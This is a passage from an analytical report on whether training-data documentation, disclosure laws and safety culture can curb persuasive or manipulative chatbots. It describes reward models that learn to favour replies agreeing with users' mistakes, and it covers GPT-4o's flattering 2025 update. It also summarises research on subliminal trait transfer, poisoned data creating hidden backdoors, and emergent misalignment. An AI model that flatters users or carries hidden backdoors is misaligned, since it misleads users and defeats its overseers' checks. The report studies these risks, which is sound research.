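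The most revealing fact is how often users preferred replies that agreed with them, which no question in the datasheet covers. Suppose that in 8,000 of the pairs the user had stated an opinion and only one of the two replies agreed with it, and that users preferred the agreeing reply 5,200 times, or 65%. That could be harmless, since the users may often have been right. So the staff check the 1,500 pairs in which the user's opinion was factually wrong, and find that users still preferred the agreeing reply 900 times, or 60%.

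What the reward model makes of this follows from the usual method of training it. The model gives each reply a score, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict users' choices by the formula

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two replies are otherwise equally good and users choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, the formula gives that reply a score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Even with this small gap, a company that picks the highest-scoring of several drafts will always choose an agreeing draft over one that is otherwise equally good, although users prefer it only 60% of the time. Training the chat model to earn high scores also pushes it toward agreeing with users.

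Reading samples would not help much. The 1,500 pairs make up 1.5% of the dataset, so a reviewer reading 100 random pairs would expect to see one or two of them, and these would look normal because each shows only a single user choosing the friendlier reply. The pattern appears only when someone sorts the pairs by whether the reply agreed with the user and counts them. A company could add that count to its datasheets as a standard question. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) takes a similar approach to security. It treats the datasheet of Gebru and colleagues as the existing standard and examines what that standard lacks.

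The data behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model would be easier to judge, because an honest datasheet would state its persuasive purpose in the first line. Ordinary user feedback is the more likely case, and its purpose sounds harmless. Even a perfect datasheet would also omit how much weight the company gave this feedback relative to other reward signals, and that weighting was part of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

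### What the law requires

Datasheets are voluntary, but the EU and California require other records, which differ in their readers and level of detail. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (such as the models behind ChatGPT), to produce a public summary of training content and technical documentation for authorities and operators. The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the Act, includes a form for the technical documentation. California's requirement comes from *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013.

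| | EU public summary | EU Model Documentation Form | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Everyone | Authorities on request; operators receive some fields | Everyone |
| Protection of trade secrets | Less detail on licensed and private data; no exact mix of sources | Authorities must keep it confidential | No exemption, but only a high-level summary |
| In application since | 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 | The same dates, for the duty behind the form | 1 January 2026, for systems released since 2022 |
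| Post-training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User feedback | Whether the company trained on user data, and from which products | A box for user data, and how the company obtained and annotated its data | Yes, if used in training, including the types of labels |
| System prompts | No | No field for them | No |

### The EU's public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a company must publish. For text, the company states whether its training data contains under a billion tokens (words or parts of words), between a billion and ten trillion, or more. It also names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it collected from, by volume of content. For licensed data, it need only state that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or something else.

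The template is designed mainly for copyright holders, who want to know whether a company used their work. The Commission also mentions privacy, consumer protection and research, but not persuasion. The information that matters for persuasion is precisely how companies curate data and train models, and the Commission says the template's design protects this from disclosure.

The summary covers post-training, so it would include the 100,000 pairs in the invented dataset, but it would reveal little about them. The company would tick "yes" for data from user interactions and state that the data were text. It would not have to mention that users had been choosing between replies, or what it did with their choices. If the company had instead paid people to label the replies, the pairs would belong under "other sources", where the template asks for a narrative description, so the public would learn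 more about them.

A company might also use the reward model only to choose between drafts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, so that the chat model never trains on the data. It is unclear whether the summary would then have to cover that data. System prompts appear to be excluded, because the template leaves out material that a model receives in operation unless the model learns from it.

Companies that train a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would change the summary significantly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A summary updated on this schedule would never have included the added feedback unless it counted as a significant change.

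### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* asks for more detail about how a company trained its model. It asks for about 400 words on the training process, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, and about 200 more on why the company made those choices. Its sample answer mentions post-training on a dataset of human preferences. The question about what the model optimises for is probably the most useful in the three legal records for assessing persuasion, because a truthful answer for the invented dataset would be "the replies that users prefer".

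Few people would read that answer. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, and national authorities can see it if they ask and give a legal reason, but they must keep it confidential. Operators automatically receive some parts of the form, such as the types of data and how the company cleaned them, but not the description of training or the reasons for it. So a firm that builds a health chatbot on someone else's model would not learn from the form that the model had been trained to please.

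Companies must document the information the form covers, but they don't have to use the form itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, providers of open-source models are exempt from keeping the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk (the Act's term for dangers on a large scale), but they must still publish the summary.

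The AI Office has been able to enforce both duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A package of amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) treats the duties for general-purpose models as current and the transition for older models as still in place. A company that does not publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

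### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers to publish 12 items about their training data. Most of them, such as sources, approximate size, copyright and personal information, resemble the EU's. Two could be more informative about persuasion. Developers must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and, for datasets with labels, what types of labels they used. For the invented dataset, the label description would be something like "which of two replies the user preferred", which would give the public more information than the EU's tick box does.

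The law is also stricter about timing, requiring a developer to post the documentation before it releases a new system or substantially modifies an old one. Fine-tuning counts as a modification if it materially changes how the system works. A change to a system prompt might also qualify, in which case the developer would have to publish documentation about its unchanged training data but could leave out the new prompt.

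The text has no exemption for trade secrets and specifies no penalty. It exempts only systems for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, and for national security or defence when only a federal body can use them.

xAI sued to block the law as it took effect. It argued that the law violated its right to free speech, since American courts treat an order to publish information as a regulation of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*, reported that the judge did not think xAI had shown that trade secrets were at stake. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech in the end, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

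The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech. He applied a test requiring that the law directly serve a substantial public interest and demand no more than necessary, and found it too early to decide whether the law met the second requirement. xAI appealed. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law remains in force.

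The case also affects what a future American law could require companies to disclose about persuasion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to demand facts rather than judgements, because courts have been hostile to laws that make companies assess their own harmfulness. The same appeals court blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it forced companies to give opinions. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026, when it blocked a requirement for companies to report on their climate-related financial risks but not a requirement to report their own emissions.

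Requiring companies to state whether their training data make a model manipulative would be much like the laws that failed. It might work better to have them publish a count, such as how often users preferred a reply that agreed with their mistakes, although companies could still dispute what qualifies as a mistake.

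## Whether documenting data changes what companies do

A duty to document training data can reduce harm only if staff write accurate records and someone reads them and changes a decision as a result. Researchers have studied how people write and read these records, mostly with small groups of engineers or on public websites, which are easier to study than leading AI companies. They know much less about whether the records change decisions.

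### How people fill in the records

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 14 people at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers. Participants first described their usual practice, then answered the full list of datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and finally discussed the exercise with the researchers.

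The participants thought documentation was useful, for example for helping colleagues find a dataset and start using it. But their own practice was improvised and focused on whether they had approval to use the data. They gave less thought to whether using it was a good idea and what might go wrong. Although many of the questions concern fairness, privacy and consent, the participants did not connect them with responsible AI. When they could not answer a question, they typically did not ask anyone else.

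Heger and colleagues warn against judging datasheets on this evidence. They gave participants all the questions at once in a Word document, with no guidance on when to answer them, whereas Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to adapt the questions and answer them as they worked. Still, a company that rushed to introduce datasheets to satisfy a rule would probably present them in much the same way as Heger and colleagues did.

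Some participants also could not tell what counted as a dataset when the data arrived continuously. This matters for persuasion because user feedback arrives that way. A team might document its feedback buttons once, when it adds them, and never look again at what users are rewarding. Participants wanted software to keep the records up to date. Such software could help by counting each month how often users preferred replies that agreed with them, though someone would still have to decide what to do about it.

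People who rely on other teams' documentation are often dissatisfied with it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations that identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building machine learning products. The documentation for public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

### Cards on Hugging Face

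The largest counts come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Uploaders can publish a dataset card, similar to a short datasheet, with each dataset. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards when the site held 24,065 datasets. Popular datasets had much more complete cards. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, which is meant to cover social effects and limitations, had the least text.

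About 84% of the section titles in the cards matched titles Hugging Face suggested, so a template strongly influences what people write about. If the site suggested a heading on persuasion, many authors would probably use it, though they might write little under it.

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) used a wider sample, the 10,000 most downloaded datasets, and found that most of the cards it collected were incomplete and hard to read. Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards and found that only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face had one, as cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

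Liang's team also ran a trial in which they added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and tracked the models' weekly downloads. Adding a card was associated with a moderate rise in downloads. This suggests that better documentation attracts users, which gives developers a selfish reason to write it. It does not show that users chose more wisely. A card that honestly describes a manipulative model should reduce downloads, at least among careful users, but the trial did not test that.

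Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, so these counts include many student exercises and abandoned experiments. They are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google records internally. They do show what happens when documentation is voluntary and nobody checks it, as is true of datasheets inside most companies.

### What engineers notice when they have a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, came closest to testing whether a datasheet changes what its readers do. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers an invented business problem and asked them to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a solution. In the problem, a chain of jewellery stores wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd chose the 171 training photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and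 89% white people, which meant that software trained on them would probably make more mistakes about women and people who aren't white.

Eleven of the engineers, selected at random, also received a datasheet stating that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to have them published. Boyd did not tell the engineers at first that the study was about ethics.

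Ten of the eleven people given a datasheet opened it, although three complained that it was long. Seven of the eleven raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the twelve who had no datasheet. This is encouraging, but the groups were very small. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

One engineer in the study joked through most of the datasheet, dismissing one part after another as irrelevant to the task. Then the engineer reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer began to feel uncomfortable. The datasheet prompted an engineer to notice a problem on six occasions, and on three of them the engineer was reading about something technical, such as how the creators had selected the images. This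 supports the idea that plain factual questions about labels and collection could also alert readers to persuasion.

Another engineer was reassured to see a datasheet, because it suggested that somebody had already raised the concerns. This engineer still read it critically, but a busier one might not have. A datasheet could then make a dataset look safer than it is.

Boyd asked the 23 engineers directly about ethical and legal issues during the interviews, and by the end all but one had named a problem. That engineer had received a datasheet but had not read it. Asking directly takes much less work than writing a datasheet, and in this study it seems to have worked at least as well. Boyd suggests asking only occasionally, because people may start to answer "no" automatically if the question appears on every form.

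There is less evidence about decisions. The four engineers who considered replacing the dataset altogether all had a datasheet, but one engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project. These were plans for an imaginary client, with no deadline and no manager who wanted the product. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o despite testers' doubts about it.

The engineers also knew what to look for, because bias in face recognition was already well known and the study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Far fewer engineers would see a warning in the words "label: the reply the user preferred", so datasheets would probably help less with persuasion, unless the form includes a question that points to the problem.

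None of this research measured whether documentation makes a model less persuasive or manipulative, and nobody seems to have published a study that did. In a fair test, two teams would train models on the same user feedback, but only one team would receive a full record of it. Researchers would then compare how often the two teams' models agree with users' mistakes.

### What the leading developers disclose

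Outsiders can rarely see the leading developers' internal records, so the best evidence about these companies concerns what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 one-point indicators covering how they built their main model, the model itself, and how people use it. In the first edition, in October 2023, the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported a marked improvement seven months later, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of that improvement had disappeared.

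| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or teams scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Where the information came from | The researchers searched public sources | All 14 submitted reports | Seven submitted reports; the researchers searched for the other six |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators on training data | 20% | 34% | 31% on how companies acquired data, 15% on what it contains |
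| Indicators on outsiders' access to the data | 20% | 7% | Now part of the 15% |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 happened because the researchers asked companies for information. Companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added about 14 points to the average score. Some also set up internal processes for producing the reports. External pressure can evidently get companies to document information and publish it.

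The pressure worked less well on training data. Of the eight developers scored in both editions, four, including OpenAI and Meta, did not improve on the data indicators, and Google's score fell. Most of the improvement came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and the team behind StarCoder, an open model for writing code. Access to the data became even rarer, which Bommasani and colleagues attribute to legal risk, since the data may contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

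The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the average would have dropped even if no company had become more secretive. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators with new ones and made others stricter, so that a vague answer no longer earned a point. They also scored xAI and the image company Midjourney for the first time, and both got 14. Only half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024, and companies whose information the researchers had to find themselves scored about half as much as the others.

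Some companies, however, disclosed less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new one. Meta's score fell from 60 points to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. Wan and colleagues point to competition and to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Google also argued that details of its training data could help people poison it by planting material to make a model misbehave.

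These pressures cannot explain everything, because IBM faces them too and still satisfied every indicator on data and computing. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the companies that came second and third. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it asks what went into it. Ordinary chatbot users can do little with such information and do not ask for it. If that is right, companies have the least commercial reason to document the data behind consumer chatbots, where persuasion matters most. OpenAI disclosed enough to satisfy one of the 12 indicators on acquiring data, and xAI satisfied none. These are the companies whose chatbots went wrong in 2025.

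Some of the new indicators would help in judging persuasion. They cover which user data a company trained on, what instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples, and what it aimed for at each stage of training. Only about half the companies disclosed the stages and aims of training, fewer than in earlier editions.

The index measures what companies publish, so a company with meticulous private datasheets could score zero on data. A high score also does not mean a model is harmless. IBM earned its points for describing how it made its model, and nobody has shown that this made the model less manipulative than others.

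### Compliance with the new laws

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new models to publish a summary of their training data. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none, although many major developers had released updated models by then. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv, a news site, that they were working on understanding the requirements. A wider search found four summaries, all from smaller developers or open projects, and a Microsoft document that resembled one.

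The researchers checked these five documents against 242 detailed criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency. Microsoft's summary for its Phi-4 model got 33%. In reply to one question about the sources of its data, Microsoft wrote only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Its summary also had no section on user data, where a company would have to mention training on its chatbot's conversations.

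A summary could score well and still give readers little information. Bria AI got 87% for transparency with a summary that listed only licensed data, for which the EU template requires very little detail.

The researchers made this count before the AI Office could impose fines. In August 2026, the Office was still sending letters to companies without detailed summaries. The letters are probably a better test of the law than the first months were, because the Office can now fine companies that ignore the duty.

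No similar count seems to have appeared for California's AB 2013, and one would be harder to carry out because the law prescribes no form for the documentation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that California once left privacy disclosures equally unstandardised, and that critics called the results "functionally useless". People in California may be able to enforce AB 2013 by suing under the state's unfair competition law, whereas the EU's AI Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue. But such a lawsuit would be about missing or inadequate documentation, not about whether the company had manipulated anyone.

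### Why an accurate record may not predict behaviour

Even a complete and honest record, read by someone with the power to act, may not be enough. A reviewer who approves a dataset based on its description assumes that the description shows roughly how the data will affect a model. Experiments since 2025 have shown that this assumption can be wrong.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything that was not a number and trained a second model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named owls far more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins,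 so the traits seem to pass through patterns that only closely related models pick up.

A datasheet for those lists could be accurate in every detail and worry nobody, and reading the data itself would not help either. Nobody has shown that a habit of flattering users spreads like this, but there is no obvious reason why it could not, and companies often train new models on text generated by older ones.

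It would still be useful for a datasheet to name the model that wrote the data. A reviewer who knew that this model tended to flatter could ask for other data or test the new model for the same tendency. A record of where data came from may therefore be more informative than a description of what the data contain, at least for text written by AI. The EU's template has fields for the models that a company used to generate training data.

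Another difficulty is that datasets can interact. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found, in experiments with small models, that adding contrasting clean data to poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger. A reviewer would normally expect clean data to make a training set safer. Datasheets describe one dataset at a time, so a reviewer could correctly approve both datasets and still miss their combined effect. The changes that made GPT-4o flatter its users had also passed their separate tests.

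*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

These experiments do not show how common such surprises are, because the researchers looked for them and in several cases designed the data to produce them. In everyday work, a description of the data is often a reasonable guide to how the model will behave. If a company finds that its users prefer replies that agree with their mistakes, it can expect a model trained on those preferences to become more agreeable. Surprising results from other data are not a good reason to ignore that warning. The experiments are mainly evidence against using documentation as a substitute for testing the finished model.

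### Finding the cause afterwards

Defenders of documentation can reply that records are useful for investigating a problem even if nobody could have predicted it from them. Once a model has started to flatter or mislead people, investigators can use the record to find out what changed since the last version and who approved the change. They can then train a version without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour goes away. In the case of the owls, investigators would learn nothing from the numbers alone, but a record of which model wrote them would give them a place to start.

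This seems right, and it changes what a company should write down. For an investigation, descriptions of individual datasets matter less than a log of which datasets the company used for each version of a model, in what order and with what weight. The company also has to keep the data, or at least a reliable copy. Datasheets cover some of this under maintenance, but they don't cover the other datasets used to train the model.

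An investigation also begins only when somebody notices the harm. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but after a subtler change the log might go unread for years. Triggering an investigation would require regular tests of how the model behaves, and a company that ran them would also learn of many problems before release.

The hardest question is whether it would be fair to blame anyone. An engineer who approved harmless-looking lists of numbers could not reasonably have foreseen the result, and being named in a record does not change that. It would be fairer to hold someone responsible for releasing the model without testing it for manipulation, or for dismissing a test that found it. The record would also have to include those decisions, who made them and why. Datasheets do not require this information, and neither OpenAI nor xAI named anyone after the failures of 2025.

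## Safety culture: what it is and whether it prevents accidents

Documentation depends on people who will delay work when they see a problem, and a safety culture should give a company more of them. Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. Workplaces where staff think the company takes safety seriously tend to have fewer injuries. It is much less clear that a company can prevent accidents by trying to improve its culture. The evidence comes from workplaces such as factories, hospitals and oil rigs.

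### The nuclear industry's answer to Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on the Chernobyl disaster. People began using it without agreeing on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance".

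Much of this version of safety culture concerns managers. They define who is responsible for what, employ enough people to do safety work without rushing, and do not reward output alone. They treat errors mainly as something to learn from. They discipline people for gross negligence, but not in a way that leads staff to hide mistakes. Before starting a task, staff ask what could go wrong. They stop and think when something unexpected happens, and they report what they find.

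Following procedures mechanically is not enough to ensure safety. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a former nuclear launch officer who disclosed that, before 1977, the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros, so the locks were in place but protected almost nothing.

The advisory group expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this. It therefore listed signs that could help someone judge whether that was true, such as staff following procedures even when they know a quicker way. Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) thought that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply the idea in practice. According to RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, there is still no universal definition. Some people mean a set of attitudes or beliefs, and others mean "the way we do things around here".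 A company's claim to have a strong safety culture is therefore hard to dispute unless someone specifies what to measure.

### From attitudes to fewer accidents

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to have committed leaders, personal responsibility, open discussion and a questioning attitude, and to study near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but happened not to.

OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 shows how these habits are supposed to work. Before adding thumbs-up data to the reward signals, an engineer with a questioning attitude would ask what users reward besides good answers. A tester who found the new model slightly off would report it even without proof, and a manager would delay the release to investigate. OpenAI went ahead with the release despite its testers' doubts. To work, a safety culture has to change what people notice, what they report and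 what they are willing to stop.

Much of the thinking on safety culture comes from research on high reliability organisations, which run complex and dangerous operations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few disasters. Their staff study every known failure, anomaly and near miss, and prepare for events that seem unlikely. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that such organisations value maintenance as well as innovation and have people with overlapping duties check one another. They also spread responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who answers for each decision. A company that copied only the shared responsibility could become less accountable, because no particular person would have to explain a decision.

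Researchers became interested in these organisations because they had good safety records. Their habits may well be worth copying, but an organisation with the same habits and a bad record would not have attracted the same attention. Inquiries into major accidents have the opposite problem because they examine only failures. They consistently find contributing faults in management, as Griffin and Curcuruto observe, but the investigators already know the outcome. Other companies may have the same faults for years without a disaster, and nobody investigates them.

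### How to measure a culture

Researchers usually measure safety culture by surveying staff about how the company treats safety. Staff might rate, for example, whether managers would really delay production for a safety problem. Their answers are known as the safety climate.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, examined 29 of these questionnaires, which had between 3 and 69 questions. Some asked about things other than safety climate, most often how dangerous the job was. A roofer will report more danger than an accountant even if the roofer's managers are excellent, so such questions make safety climate look more closely related to injuries than it is.

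The alternative is to send inspectors. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA does this at nuclear plants. A team of international experts watches the work, reads documents, interviews and surveys staff, and examines the organisation's past decisions. This takes far more effort than a questionnaire, but the team can compare what people say with what they did.

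### Climate and injuries

Two large reviews have combined the results of many surveys. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, studied what correlates with safe behaviour and with accidents. Beus and colleagues studied only injuries, but separated those that happened before the survey from those after it. Both reviews report correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means a better safety climate goes with fewer injuries. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

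| What the researchers compared | Correlation | Share of variation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's climate and its safe behaviour | 0.51 | 26% | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's climate and its accidents and injuries | −0.39 | 15% | Christian and colleagues |
| One person's view of the climate and that person's accidents and injuries | −0.14 | 2% | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 6% | Beus and colleagues |
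| A group's past injuries and its climate | −0.29 | 8% | Beus and colleagues |

Safety climate is related to accidents, but only modestly. The relationship is stronger for groups than for individuals, which fits the idea that culture is shared. It also does not seem to result merely from the same people reporting both the climate and their accidents. Among individuals, Christian and colleagues found that climate was somewhat more closely related to officially recorded accidents (−0.20) than to self-reported ones (−0.13).

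The last two rows of the table matter most to anyone hoping to prevent accidents by improving culture. Suppose a shelf collapses in a warehouse and injures two people, and a month later the staff rate the company's attitude to safety as poor. The poor rating is correlated with injuries, but the injuries came first and may have caused it. Of the 53 results that Beus and colleagues collected, 42 related safety climate to injuries that had already happened. Past injuries predicted a group's climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, although the researchers call the difference very small. They conclude that each probably influences the other.

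An earlier review by Sharon Clarke, which Beus and colleagues cite, found the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for past ones. It mixed results for groups and individuals, so the comparison is less reliable. Either way, safety climate predicts later injuries to some extent.

The relationship between survey results and injuries also weakened the longer researchers went on counting injuries after the survey. The correlation varies widely around its average, too. Beus and colleagues estimate that in most settings the true figure lies between −0.65 and 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may not go with fewer injuries.

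Results also differed between aspects of safety climate. Managers' commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries (−0.30, from ten results), which suggests that a company that wants fewer accidents should start with its executives. Good communication about safety was associated with slightly more injuries (0.19), but that figure comes from only four small studies. It could easily be due to chance, or people who talk openly about safety may simply report more of their injuries. Personal responsibility, which is central to Rogiers and colleagues' proposal, was not among the six aspects of climate that Beus and colleagues could test against later injuries.

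*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) expresses the usual view in calling safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes. This is fair as a statement about prediction, but it doesn't show that improving safety climate prevents accidents.

### What would show that culture prevents accidents

A better safety climate prevents accidents only if it changes behaviour and that behaviour affects accidents. Christian and colleagues tested a model in which climate affects how much staff know and care about safety, which affects how safely they work and, in turn, accidents. The data supported the model as a whole, but the results for safety knowledge fit it badly. Knowledge was closely related to safe behaviour (0.61) but hardly at all to accidents (−0.11, which could be chance), and nearly all the factors that the model places further from accidents, such as climate, predicted them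 better. Training staff to recognise manipulation might therefore change how they work without much effect on the product.

Most of the studies in this review measured safety climate and accidents at about the same time. They can show that the two are correlated, but understaffing, for example, could cause both a poor climate and more injuries. Studies that survey staff first and count injuries afterwards rule out the possibility that those injuries caused the low scores, but understaffing could still explain both.

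Better evidence comes from companies that tried to improve safety. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* followed manufacturing employees through a programme to make their behaviour safer, and surveyed the safety climate at the start and a year later. Employees who thought safety training was more important worked more safely. However, it also warns that climate scores and behaviour may not change by the same amount. A company that pays its managers for higher scores could therefore raise the scores without making behaviour much safer.

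A randomised trial would be even more convincing. A hospital group could randomly choose which wards received a programme to improve culture, then compare harm to patients in those wards and the others. If the programme taught nurses to report mistakes, reported mistakes would rise while actual mistakes might fall, so the researchers would have to measure harm another way, such as by reading patients' records. Injury counts also depend on reporting, and a count can be low because workers are afraid to report injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus.

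### The objection that nobody can install a culture

In 2009 the sociologist Susan Silbey objected that engineers often treat culture as a technology that an organisation can install, like an operating system. Kroll and colleagues apply this objection to AI companies, arguing that culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to object, but whether the objection changes anything depends on who has authority, how the company rewards people, and whether it has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

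The two groups explain the Chernobyl disaster differently. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test, and suggest that a questioning attitude might have prevented the explosion. Kroll and colleagues point out that the test fell to the night shift because it had been delayed for many hours while the plant kept up its power output so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. A more questioning crew might still have stopped the test, but somebody with more authority had already put production first.

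A lack of questioning is an even weaker explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A few engineers warned repeatedly that it was too cold to launch, but managers under pressure at NASA and its contractor went ahead. Kroll and colleagues conclude that people who object need protection and a real ability to affect the decision. Appointing an official critic does not provide these. They cite experiments in which people assigned to argue the other side had little effect on a team when the other members knew they were playing a part.

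The disagreement also affects how much protection a company can expect from having several safety measures. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the Swiss cheese model, in which each measure has holes but the holes rarely line up. They list safety culture as one measure, alongside others such as adversarial testing and information security. If three measures each miss one problem in ten and fail independently, only one problem in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three fail for the same reason, such as pressure to release before a competitor, as many as one in ten could get through. Safety culture is particularly likely to fail together with the other measures because the same executives influence all of them.

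Kroll and colleagues do not reject safety culture, and they accept that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety, for example by helping junior staff to overrule senior ones. Their evidence consists mainly of histories of disasters. Like all accident inquiries, these do not show how often companies under the same pressures avoided disaster. The objection is still persuasive, and research on safety climate partly supports it, since managers' commitment was the best predictor of later injuries.

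### The case for assessing culture anyway

Wasil and colleagues want regulators to require AI developers to prove that they keep risks below set limits. This proof might include evidence of a company's safety culture or a sufficient score in an independent assessment, which they model on the IAEA's visits to nuclear plants. The EU Code of Practice now also has a measure on risk culture.

This partly answers Silbey. An assessor can ask how many people work on safety, what earns a promotion, and what happened the last time someone asked for a delay. These questions concern power and resources, and several are already in the IAEA's 1991 report. A record of past decisions is also harder to fake than a set of attitudes. In OpenAI's case, an assessor could have asked which releases in the past two years testers had doubts about, and counted how many the company delayed.

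Wasil and colleagues offer no evidence that organisations with better safety culture scores have fewer accidents. Their proposal relies on the nuclear industry's example, and an AI company could learn to pass inspections as it does other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety, and a good official score would help it do so. The assessment would probably be worth having if assessors focused on decisions and published their reasons, but much less so if they produced a single number.

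An assessment would also have to cover persuasion explicitly. Wasil and colleagues give eight example categories of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control. The closest to persuasion is misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions. A chatbot that gradually made its users more dependent on its approval would not fit any of the eight, so a company could score very highly on safety culture without anyone asking whether its chatbot does this.

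### Why persuasion is a harder case

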